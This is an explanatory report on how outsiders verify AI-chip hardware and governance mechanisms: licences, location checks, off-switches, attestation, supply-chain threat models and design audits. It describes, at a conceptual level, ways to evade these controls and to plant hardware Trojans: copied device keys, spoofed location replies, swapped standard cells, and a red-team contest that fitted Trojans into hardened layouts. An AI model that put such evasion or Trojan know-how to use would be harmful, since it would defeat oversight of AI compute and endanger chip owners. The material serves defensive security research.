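# Third-party verification of hardware security: design audits, manufacturing trust and key provisioning

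## What has to be verified, and why can a chip not vouch for itself?

In third-party verification of hardware security, people who did not design, make or buy a chip try to establish whether it behaves as its maker states. Bank cards and passports have long depended on this work because they hold secret keys in circuits that their users cannot inspect. Companies train and run advanced AI models on a small class of expensive data-centre processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Interest in verification has grown recently because some researchers and legislators want to build rules about AI into those processors or into hardware beside them.

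A governance mechanism is a function in or beside an AI chip that reports, proves or limits how or where somebody uses the chip. It might report which country the chip is in, or stop the chip when its licence runs out. An export-control office could use one to catch smuggling, and two rival states could use one to check that each keeps to a limit on AI training. Those who rely on the mechanism are usually far from the chip and see only the messages it sends. They can trust those messages only if they can trust the circuit that produced them and the keys inside it have stayed secret.

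### Where the rule can sit

Firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, is the quickest place to put a rule. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Washington think tank CNAS proposed a security module that would let a chip run only with up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. An early version could reach exported chips as a firmware update, since chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already contain many of the necessary parts. But CNAS warned that the commercial versions of those parts typically do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

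Location reporting can work through software in much the same way. Nvidia has built an optional check that estimates where a GPU is from the delay in its exchanges with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the request cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some means of tracking advanced AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to one of the bill's sponsors, Nvidia has privately called this feasible.

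*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the rule out of the AI chip and into a guarantee processor, a small separate processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It has access to the data and instructions passing in either direction and checks them against agreed rules. A protective enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to open it, a detection system wipes the secrets on both, including the private key that signs reports, and optionally ruins the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Guarantee processors on many devices could pool their records and sign a statement that a model took less than a given amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure. They could also block a chip whose owner fails to install a firmware update every three months or so. Petrie and colleagues want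 the whole design to be open source and every party that relies on it to be satisfied with the monitoring of its supply chain.

The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead scatters thousands of small authorisation blocks across the AI chip. Each block controls a small but necessary operation, such as routing data left or right, and stops it whenever the block's usage allowance is zero. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. To raise it, the block generates a nonce, a random number used once, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises use. The authoriser returns a licence valid only for that nonce. With 128-bit nonces, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one with an existing licence at about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks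 would take up roughly half a per cent of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the ordinary logic around them.

Both designs are still some way from production. Ansari (2026) surveys twenty such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies these two as "requires R&D", and expects them to fail in different ways. An enclosure is easier to harden, but the guarantee processor inside it is a single point of failure. Scattered blocks avoid that problem but are exposed across the chip, with no tamper-proof boundary around them. A cheaper option would reuse the performance counters that GPUs already contain. Ansari judges it the weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware can access the counters and engineers designed them for debugging.

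### One chip, from code to customer

Nvidia's engineers describe the logic of a data-centre GPU in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which looks much like a computer program. One line might turn output F off whenever inputs A and B are both on, or inputs C and D are both on. The design company rarely writes all of this code. Designers often license finished portions, such as memory controllers, from firms like Synopsys, Cadence and Rambus, according to *ZTEE*, an essay on trust in chip supply chains by the cryptocurrency research company Flashbots.

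Design software, for which Synopsys and Cadence are again the largest suppliers, converts the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Engineers then turn the netlist into a layout, a layered drawing of the chip in the GDSII file format. For this they need the process design kit (PDK) from the foundry, the factory that will make the chip. The kit contains the foundry's drawing rules and its standard cells, small ready-made circuits that the layout repeats many times. Foundries usually keep these kits secret, and their confidentiality agreements also cover any layout made with them, so a company often cannot publish its layout even if it wants to.

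The layout goes to the foundry, which for Nvidia's AI chips is mainly TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC prints it layer by layer onto a silicon wafer that holds dozens of copies. The next steps are to cut up the wafer, mount each chip on a base with its memory, and test it. TSMC does much of this work itself for AI chips, and packaging and test contractors (OSATs) such as ASE or Amkor do the rest. Flashbots estimates that up to ten parties may gain access to a chip between the foundry and the buyer.

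The next stage is provisioning, the factory steps that give the chip its keys, certificates and permanent settings. Every chip needs a device key, a secret that no other chip shares. Either outside equipment generates the key and writes it into the chip, often by burning tiny fuses, or the chip generates its own. The chip's designer normally sets the procedure, though the equipment may be in a contractor's factory. Server manufacturers such as Foxconn and Dell then build the GPUs into servers, and cloud companies buy a large share of these servers.

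The chip's root of trust holds its keys and checks the first software to run. When the customer first switches the machine on, the root of trust measures the firmware and signs a report about it. An attestation service, usually the maker's own, compares the report with records from the factory. Some companies handle most of this chain alone. Intel, for example, designs and manufactures the processors that have its SGX and TDX security features and runs their attestation service.

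### What a signed report consists of

The report counts as evidence because it is digitally signed. A signer has two matching numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key and a message to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check whether the matching private key signed exactly that message, and the check fails if even one letter has changed. With a well-chosen algorithm, nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key on today's computers.

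A certificate identifies the owner of a public key, which the key alone cannot do. It is a short statement, such as "this public key belongs to a genuine GPU of this model", signed by someone else. For chips, the maker uses its endorsement key to certify that device keys belong to genuine chips. The endorsement key may have its own certificate, signed with a key higher up, and so on to a root key, which the verifier has to accept on trust. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's GPUs by outside researchers, describes such a chain, which the verifier completes with a root certificate stored locally.

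Attestation combines the two. The device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and a remote verifier checks the chain of signatures up to what *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calls "the manufacturer's root of trust". An Nvidia device's statement contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the underlying firmware or configuration changes. The verifier downloads a list of permitted fingerprints from Nvidia, checks the signatures on the list, and compares the permitted fingerprints with those in the statement.

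Customers can already use this at scale. In 2026 Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that has its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs sign such measurements daily or on demand. A second Nvidia service compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia therefore designs the chip, certifies its key, supplies the reference values and judges the result. This arrangement is sensible for a data-centre operator who trusts Nvidia and worries about a misconfigured machine or an intruder who has replaced some firmware.

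### Why a perfect report settles so little

Suppose the signature fits the public key, the certificates lead up to the root, and all the fingerprints match the list. Each of these checks is arithmetic on numbers that arrived over a network. From them, the verifier learns only that someone able to use a certified private key signed the message and, if the message includes a fresh nonce from the verifier, that the signature is recent. To conclude that a genuine, unaltered chip is running this firmware, the verifier must also assume that only the chip can use the key and that the chip signs only true measurements. Both are assumptions about the hardware that the verifier was trying to check.

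Anyone who kept a copy of a device key at the factory can write a report on an ordinary laptop, fill in the expected fingerprints from the public list, and sign it with the key. Nothing in the report will show that it is forged. Flashbots explains that a user who trusts such a report will encrypt confidential data for what seems to be secure hardware, and the person with the copied key will be able to read it.

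An altered circuit can defeat verification even if the key is never stolen. The fingerprints cover firmware and configuration, not transistors, so a chip with an extra circuit that leaks data, or without a circuit that should count operations, still runs the standard firmware and produces the standard fingerprints. A second circuit to measure the first would not help, because the same factory would make both.

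Petrie's authorisation blocks avoid part of this problem. In the main design they store only the authoriser's public key, so a thief who reads out a block gains nothing. But someone who steals the authoriser's private key can license any chip, and no one can tell remotely whether a block checks licences or accepts them all. Location checks share this weakness. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that GPU attestation requires trust in the vendor's hierarchy of keys and gives no information on where the machine physically is. A delay measurement can add a distance, but only to whatever device holds the key.

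### Five claims inside "this chip can be trusted"

If the chip cannot supply the missing premises, outsiders have to get them from somewhere else, and it helps to take them apart. Someone who trusts a chip with a governance mechanism is accepting five things:

1. The design does what its makers state and nothing more.
2. The silicon matches the design.
3. The keys in each chip are unique, and nobody else holds them.
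4. The maker certifies only genuine chips.
5. All of this stays true while the chip is in use.

They call for different evidence. To verify the design, an outsider needs the RTL or something close to it. It is hard to establish that the design does nothing more than it should, because a test can show that a function works but can hardly show that no other function exists. Closed designs make this harder still. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined six kinds of data path between a computer's main processor and an Nvidia GPU and could not determine the security of one, because Nvidia does not publish the software that runs it.

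If the silicon does not match the design, the altered circuit has to exist somewhere on the chip, so in principle someone can find it. Flashbots notes that a compromised key need not leave any such trace. The chip can be physically identical to one whose key nobody copied, so no inspection of the finished product can establish that a key is unique. The evidence has to come from how and when the key was created.

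Certification depends on how whoever controls the endorsement key behaves. That party can issue a certificate for a key that never belonged to any chip, and every verifier will accept it. The last claim, about use, covers what happens after delivery, including firmware updates and physical attacks by an owner with years to work on the chip. Ansari argues that nobody can promise to keep out a determined state, so governance hardware should follow the model of nuclear safeguards and aim for tamper-evidence, meaning that interference leaves marks an inspector can find.

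The chip is trustworthy only if all five claims hold. An outsider who is 95 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 77 per cent sure that all five hold (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The claims are not really independent, because an insider in the right job at the maker could both copy device keys and sign false certificates. Confidence in one of those claims should therefore depend partly on confidence in the other.

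### A backdoor against the owner, or a rule the owner can evade

People with a stake in these claims fear opposite failures. The chip's owner, or the owner's government, fears a backdoor, meaning a hidden function that would let the maker, or a state with power over the maker, spy on the work, corrupt it or switch the chip off. Even a known mechanism can cause similar unease. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) notes that hardware for monitoring large AI developers could also be used to surveil people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

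The regulator or treaty partner fears evasion. An owner might extract a device key, move it to a machine in a permitted country, and have that machine answer location checks for a chip somewhere else. The maker might keep a spare authorisation key for favoured customers, or ship one batch in which the counter records only half of the operations. Petrie sets two security goals for the authorisation blocks. They have to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, and nobody must be able to exploit them to stop legitimate use, leak data or manipulate computations.

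A measure against one fear can make the other worse. An enclosure that erases its secrets when opened keeps the owner from tampering with the rule, but it also means the owner can't open a working device to look for a backdoor without destroying it.

China's dispute with Nvidia in 2025 shows what can happen when a government fears a backdoor in a chip and there is no agreed way to test for one. Nvidia had developed the H20 chip to comply with US restrictions on exports to China. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over concerns that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. The regulator's stated grounds were indirect. It cited unnamed American AI experts, who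 had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature, and calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", but the regulator had asked for "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). A commentary on the social media account of the People's Daily then demanded "convincing security proofs", according to InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*, although China Media Project disputes the many headlines that attributed the commentary to the newspaper itself.

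Nvidia's denial may well be true, but the regulator had no means of checking it and Nvidia had no ready way to prove it. Attestation reports would not have helped, because an H20 with a hidden shutdown circuit would produce the same report as one without, under Nvidia's own root key. Full design files would have exposed the company's most valuable secrets without showing that the chips on sale matched the design.

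Nvidia went on to argue the general case in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. The company argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that hostile actors will eventually find. CNAS had argued the year before that on-chip governance needs no secret access, only licences and checks that the owner knows about. That answers the complaint about secrecy but does less to answer the one about a single point of failure, which also applies to an open licensing scheme. One danger Petrie lists is that someone might destroy every copy of the authorisation keys, after which the chips would never run again.

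By 12 August Beijing had urged local companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Fear of a backdoor was probably not the only motive. When Chinese firms later had the prospect of buying Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese commentary examined in ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* focused mostly on erratic American policy and the risk that Washington would cut off supplies again.

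## Who could subvert the chip, and at which step of its making?

Beijing's suspicion of the H20 was hard to test partly because it was so general. An auditor needs a threat model, which sets out who might alter the chip, what they could change and what traces the change would leave. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes covert adversaries from overt ones. A covert adversary cheats only if nobody is likely to notice. An overt adversary no longer cares about being noticed, like a state that openly abandons a treaty and assigns thousands of engineers to removing the restrictions on its chips. The risk of inspection can deter a covert adversary, but stopping an overt one takes a mechanism that withstands the attack or disables the chip.

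### Who has access

| Who | What they could change | What trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Logic in the RTL, which every later file and every chip then contains | A passage in the RTL; the silicon still matches the design files |
| Supplier of a licensed block | A hidden function inside that block | A passage in the block's code, which the supplier may not disclose |
| Design-software vendor | The netlist or layout, as the software produces it | A difference between the RTL and the netlist or layout |
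| Foundry | Gates, wiring, the silicon's chemistry, or the number of chips made | A difference between silicon and layout, but none on surplus copies of a genuine chip |
| One foundry employee | The layout file, before production starts | The same difference, and perhaps an entry in a file log |
| OSAT | Parts inside the package, test results, permanent settings | Extra or different silicon; settings that depart from the specification |
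| Shipper or warehouse | The whole device, or a part on its circuit board | A broken seal, a wrong serial number, a missing certificate |
| Owner | Circuits on its own chips; the voltage while a chip runs | Cuts or an opened enclosure, but often nothing after a brief voltage disturbance |
| State | Any of the above, through whomever it can compel | The same traces, perhaps with false records to explain them |

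Copied keys are missing from the table because they change nothing on the chip.

If the designer hid the function, comparing the chip with its layout will not reveal it, because the layout contains it too. Research on Trojans usually avoids this problem by assuming that most of the supply chain can be trusted. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) treats only the foundry as untrusted. *CITADEL* (2026), which uses language models to write Trojans for testing defences, treats the foundry and the original designer as trusted, but not the company that integrates the design. Such assumptions keep a study manageable, but with a governance mechanism there may be no step that all sides trust.

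A foundry can also cheat without altering the chips, by making more than were ordered. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) lists overproduction among the threats from fabrication plants. This matters a good deal for a scheme that depends on counting chips, because the surplus chips are physically sound but appear in no register. Petrie and Aarne see a similar gap if a separate company adds guarantee processors to finished AI chips, since someone could divert some of the chips first. Putting the guarantee processor on the same silicon as the AI chip would make this harder.

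Attacks later in the supply chain require less skill. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of neurotechnology security, notes that swapping a device for an identical-looking counterfeit is easier than altering its circuits and can be just as effective.

The owner may not be who it appears to be. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. What an owner can do depends on its resources, which Ansari divides into three tiers. Companies that want to save on licences or avoid reporting will mostly attack firmware and software. Well-funded groups outside government could use commercially available equipment to disturb the voltage as the chip checks a licence, or to work out secrets from its power consumption. States have laboratories that can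 open a chip and edit its wiring.

States can also subvert the design. Petrie and Aarne expect that a covert state operation could involve hundreds of specialists, and point out that countries subject to a treaty may help design the mechanism that checks them. One of these countries might push for an enclosure design that is vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. A planted weakness can look like an honest mistake, so even an auditor who finds it may not be able to tell whether it was deliberate.

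### Added circuits, swapped cells and altered doping

Most hardware Trojans have two parts. The payload does the damage, for example by leaking a key, corrupting a result or shutting the chip down. The trigger keeps the payload dormant until a rare condition occurs, so that ordinary testing doesn't set it off.

An additive Trojan puts new gates and wires into the layout. The attacker has to find free space for them, because a larger chip would be obvious, and has to connect them to something worth attacking. According to Trippel and colleagues, the attacker also faces a trade-off in designing the trigger. A complex trigger needs many gates, which may measurably change the chip's power use or timing. A simpler one needs fewer, but a routine test may set it off by chance. A2, a Trojan that researchers published in 2016, largely avoids both problems with a tiny analogue trigger that is very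 unlikely to fire by accident. Even an ordinary digital trigger is small for an AI chip. Flashbots estimates that a circuit that recognises a particular 64-bit value needs more than 400 transistors, or about one in every 200 million transistors on an H100.

An attacker can change what a chip computes without changing its number of cells, by replacing one standard cell with another from the same library. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied electron-microscope images of chips from four manufacturing generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In each generation they found cells with different functions that looked the same or nearly so, mostly a gate and its logical opposite. They then used such swaps to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor, that gives a program privileges it should not have. In 2019, Trippel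 and colleagues knew of no Trojan based on substituting or removing circuitry that was both stealthy and controllable.

Dorschel and colleagues note that one person with access to the files can make this kind of change alone. That person could be a foundry employee or an intruder who intercepts the layout on its way to the foundry. Honest foundry staff will then manufacture the altered chip by the normal procedure.

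The smallest changes leave the drawn shapes as they were and alter the doping, the impurities added to control how silicon conducts. This can change what a transistor does with no obvious sign in an ordinary image, but it gains the attacker less. Trippel and colleagues consider the Trojans that researchers have built this way to be simple and hard to control, and expect testing after manufacture to expose them. Flashbots raises a more worrying use. An attacker could make the secret that a chip derives from its own manufacturing variation easier to guess, and the chip would still do everything its specification requires.

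Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom to alter the silicon, so they limit their study to swapped cells. An audit can still make an attack more expensive and more likely to be detected.

### Every chip, or only a few

A foundry prints chips through masks, which work like stencils for each layer. Anyone who alters the layout or a mask alters every chip printed from it. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than edits to individual chips, because one change reaches a whole production run, while editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. Any chip sampled from the run will contain the change, so comparing the chips with each other won't reveal it. The inspector needs a trusted reference from outside the run.

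A targeted attacker alters only a few units, perhaps by editing them with an ion beam, adding a part inside the package or swapping a device on its way to a particular customer. The altered chips differ from unaltered ones, but a random sample will probably miss them. A foundry could also alter one whole batch of wafers by printing it from a second set of masks or doping it differently.

The attacker's approach depends largely on their aim. According to Petrie and Aarne, stealing sensitive data might take one compromised device, while escaping a licensing rule might take thousands or millions. An owner who fears a backdoor must therefore worry about the particular chips in its own building, and a regulator mainly about attacks that scale. Getting past the authorisation blocks that Petrie proposes would take thousands of precise edits per chip, or tens of millions to free 10,000 chips. Most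 common ion-beam tools are also too coarse to edit the latest chips. An attacker needs none of these edits if someone has already weakened the blocks in the layout. To guard against that, Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a statistical sample of the chips.

A flaw in every chip can benefit some parties more than others, because only those who know about it can use it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state that secretly finds a way to free a very large number of devices from the rules. If changes to the rules require that state's signature, it can refuse to sign the fix and remain the only party not bound by them.

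### A contest at 7 nanometres

Designers can try to leave a dishonest foundry no room for extra circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025), published in the cryptographic hardware journal TCHES, describes a contest that tested this. Four teams with 23 designers in total hardened the layouts of six cryptographic circuits, and a red team of three experts tried to insert Trojans into them. The designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. Fourteen teams signed up, but only four passed the qualifying round, which required a valid, improved layout of every circuit.

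The circuits ranged from about 10,000 to 264,000 cells and used a freely available academic process design kit for a 7-nanometre process. The designers could shrink the chip, rearrange cells, add working logic and reroute wires, as long as the circuit still worked, met its timing requirements and followed the manufacturing rules. The organisers banned filler cells, which have no logical function, because an attacker can remove them. The red team prepared 36 Trojans to leak secrets, corrupt results or waste power. Each added less than half a per cent to the number of cells. The team used the industry's standard procedure for small late design changes to insert them, and each attempt took only tens of minutes.

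The hardening helped. Most attempts failed or produced a layout that broke the manufacturing rules. But no team eliminated all the free space and free wiring tracks in any circuit. Using its most aggressive setting, the red team fitted every Trojan into every hardened layout, usually with some violations. In one circuit, the winning team had removed every run of 20 or more adjoining free sites, but the red team still inserted a Trojan that leaked data without breaking any manufacturing rules.

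After the contest, the red team improved its methods and tried all 36 Trojans on each of the three best teams' final layouts, making 108 attempts. Of these, 18 produced layouts free of violations, compared with one under the contest methods. Knechtel and colleagues report an overall success rate of 84 per cent, but the 18 clean insertions are firmer evidence because the higher figure includes layouts that the red team judged an attacker could repair by hand.

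The organisers helped the attackers by telling them which parts of each circuit held sensitive data and what the timing limits were, which a foundry employee might have to work out from the layout. But the red team could not improve its techniques or make repairs by hand during the contest, which favoured the defenders. Nobody manufactured the chips, and Knechtel and colleagues accept that testing afterwards might have exposed these Trojans. Even so, the result agrees with Trippel and colleagues' study of more than 60 layouts, in which the defences that worked still left tens to thousands of ways to insert an attack. A tightly packed layout makes it harder for a foundry to insert a Trojan, but it does not remove the need to inspect the silicon.

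### Subverted equipment so far

Knechtel and colleagues cite five studies in which researchers built working Trojans into real chips. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a foundry doing this to a customer.

Subversion of other kinds of equipment is well documented. Journalists revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970 and sold governments around the world cipher machines whose messages the two agencies could read. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that US National Security Agency staff opened parcels of network equipment on their way to foreign customers and installed surveillance implants. In September 2024, pagers and handheld radios that Israeli intelligence had fitted with explosives blew up across Lebanon, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands.

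Other well-known cases remain suspicions. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips on server boards from the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and no such board has appeared in public. In 2012 two researchers reported a backdoor in a chip sold for military use. Its maker, Microsemi, replied that it had not designed in any way to bypass the customer's security. An undocumented function built for testing can look much the same from the outside as one built for spying.

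In the documented cases, the attacker either controlled the manufacturer or intercepted the goods before they reached the customer. Neither method requires secretly altering a chip at a leading foundry, which is technically harder and puts a larger business at risk. An audit that spent its whole budget searching silicon for altered transistors would leave the more likely attacks unchecked.

### Would a large maker take the risk?

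A company such as Nvidia or TSMC sells to customers worldwide and could lose many of them if someone proved it had planted a Trojan. Flashbots mentions the argument that the threat of detection alone will prevent most Trojans, but considers it insufficient. Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the penalty. If exposure would cost a company $500 billion but the chance of exposure is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $500 million, and a government might well think the Trojan is worth more than that. A bribed employee would bear hardly any of the company's loss.

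Concern for reputation also deters backdoors more than it deters evasion. Customers would abandon a maker that spied on them, but many would not mind one whose chips secretly undercounted their computation. Petrie and Aarne compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed, even though the company was well known and had a lot to lose.

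A state can change a company's incentives by ordering it to cooperate, forbidding it to talk, and protecting it from prosecution at home. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that governments may get companies under their jurisdiction to falsify records, so the paperwork might help hide the subversion. The risk to Crypto AG's reputation for Swiss neutrality did not deter its owners, who used that reputation to sell rigged cipher machines.

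States also risk damaging an industry they depend on if a Trojan is exposed, and a larger operation gives more people the chance to reveal it. In ordinary trade, these risks probably make a Trojan in every chip of a leading product unlikely. They would deter a state less under a treaty that limits its own AI development, because a hidden exemption could be worth far more to it than a chipmaker's exports.

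## How can outsiders examine a design they did not write?

Comparing a chip with its layout cannot expose a function that the designer hid, so somebody has to examine the design itself. For a governance mechanism, the examiner should not work for the designer.

### The specification comes first

An auditor needs a written specification of what the design should do before looking for departures from it. For example, the specification for a counter that records how many operations an AI chip performs must state whether the counter keeps its value when the power fails and whether it includes operations on low-precision numbers. If the specification leaves either point open, a designer can choose the option that makes cheating easier, and auditors will not count that choice as a fault in any later check.

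The most useful specifications contain requirements that an auditor can test. OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that ships in Google's Chromebooks. Its *Identities and Root Keys* requires the hardware to isolate the root key from software once the factory has finished setting up the chip, which an auditor can check. A specification for a governance mechanism also needs to list what the circuit must never do, such as send out a customer's data, and an owner who fears a backdoor cares mostly about that list.

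The threat model limits what the later steps can establish. In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined a circuit that stores keys and runs the new encryption and signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. They assumed an attacker who controls all the software on the host computer but cannot touch the card or measure its power consumption, so their results apply only to attacks by hostile software.

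### Reading the code

Reading the code is the step most likely to reveal a function that nobody thought to ask about, but it is slow. Including test code, the OpenTitan project has more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog, the language of its RTL. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need over a year of full-time work to read it once.

A security flaw may be a single wrong value in the design. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for flaws that competition organisers had planted in versions of OpenTitan. In one block, a parameter fixed at 1 disabled the masking that keeps an attacker from working out an encryption key from the chip's power consumption. The block would still encrypt correctly, so testing its output would not reveal the change.

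The maker's own tests are weak evidence, and an auditor can measure how many faults they miss. Park and colleagues used a program to change one random bit of a netlist at a time, then ran the existing tests on each altered design. Across three modules, the tests detected 303 of 399 changes, or 76 per cent. Some changes had no effect on behaviour, so the tests detected between 80 and 93 per cent of those that did. In the module that decrypts incoming keys, they detected only about half. OpenTitan publishes a different measure, coverage, which is above 90 per cent. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercise, but a test can exercise a line of code without detecting that its result is wrong.

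AI models can now do some of the reviewing. An earlier version of Park and colleagues' circuit had passed all its tests despite having four security flaws. Two let hostile software recover a stored key, and the other two were missing checks that should have rejected malformed signatures. A chip that runs only with a signed licence depends on such checks. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the whole design six times and simply asked it for a review. It found both key flaws every time, but found one of the missing checks only three times and the other only once. When they told it which part to examine, it found every flaw in that part in all 54 sessions.

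Next, they planted new one-line flaws, which more closely resemble sabotage. The model found the ones in the signature checker in all 20 sessions, but the ones in the key-handling code in only 3 of 20, even though the request named the right part of the design. The test used only eight planted flaws and one model, so the rates could easily differ elsewhere. Still, a clean report from an AI reviewer is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with the key handling. *SecRTL-Bench* (2026) found that current models are considerably better at diagnosing security weaknesses in RTL, which is mostly what an auditor needs, than at repairing them.

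### Numbers that nobody explains

Readers of a security design will also come across constants, and may not be able to tell why the designer chose them. In a famous case from cryptography, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves in 2000 that much of the web now uses for digital signatures. Each curve came from a seed, an arbitrary-looking number that anyone could put through a hash function to get some of the curve's parameters. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from.

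Because nobody can run the hash backwards, the NSA could not have picked a weak curve and then computed a seed for it. But it could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the agency knew about. According to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, is said to have generated the seeds in 1997. Schneier (2023) reports in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds* that Solinas later tried to reconstruct them but had forgotten the phrase he used. People had some reason to doubt the story, because the NSA did use the constants of another standard, the Dual_EC random-number generator, to plant a backdoor in it.

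The answer came only in October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that one of its internal models had found it in under half an hour. Solinas had remembered the seeds coming from a phrase, but according to Anthropic they came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the clock. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he had reproduced the result. The finding makes a backdoor in the curves much less plausible, though a note in the original standard on how the seeds were generated could have made the search unnecessary.

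A chip designer can make it harder to rig a constant by publishing the method for choosing it before using it, for example by taking the constant from the digits of pi. The designer can still choose among pi and other well-known numbers, and among several ways of turning digits into a constant, so a dishonest one could try many combinations. Secret constants are harder to check. OpenTitan's design calls for some values that the chip's maker fixes in the gates and hides from software. The maker can't publish those values, so an outsider would have to watch how it chooses them.

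### Proving that the key cannot reach the debug port

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of trial runs. The auditor writes a property, and a program either proves that the circuit always satisfies it or produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that makes the circuit violate the property.

Suppose a chip has four registers, numbered 0 to 3, that engineers can read through a debug port. Register 3 holds the device key, so the designer adds a guard that makes the port return zero for address 3 once the chip has left the factory. But addresses have three bits, and the circuit that selects the register uses only the last two. Address 7 (111 in binary) therefore selects the same register as address 3 (011), and the guard does not block it because it checks for exactly 011. A tester who tries only the four documented addresses will not find the flaw.

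"The port never outputs the key" would be a poor way to state the property, since a circuit that leaks the key with every bit reversed would satisfy it. A better way is to imagine two copies of the chip that differ only in their keys, k₁ and k₂, and receive the same inputs x. If D is the output of the debug port at clock cycle t, the auditor requires that

D(k₁, x, t) = D(k₂, x, t)

for all keys, all inputs and all cycles. If the outputs ever differ, something about the key has escaped. The program turns both copies into one large logical formula and searches for a case where the equation fails. Here it would return address 7 and two keys that give different outputs. After the designer corrects the guard, the program can prove that no such case remains.

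A tester could have tried all eight addresses. If a trigger waits for one particular 64-bit value, trying every value at a billion a second would take about 585 years, but a formal tool can often solve for the value directly.

Information-flow tools perform a similar check with less effort. They attach a mark to the key and follow it through every gate that the key can affect. This produces some false alarms, because the mark can remain on a signal after the key's effect has cancelled out. Paria and colleagues used such a tool on the buggy OpenTitan and found a path from the encryption key to a register that ordinary software can read. They used a property check to find a similar leak in another block.

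The proof covers only the stated property, and the strict version above is too strong for a useful chip to meet. A signature depends on the signing key, so if signatures can reach the debug port, the two copies will differ. The auditor must exempt the signing circuit's output and then examine that circuit separately, because a leak disguised as a signature would pass. The model also leaves out power consumption. Many proofs cover only a limited number of clock cycles after the chip starts. On a one-gigahertz chip, a check of 1,000 cycles covers a millionth of a second, while a Trojan with a 32-bit counter could wait over four seconds.

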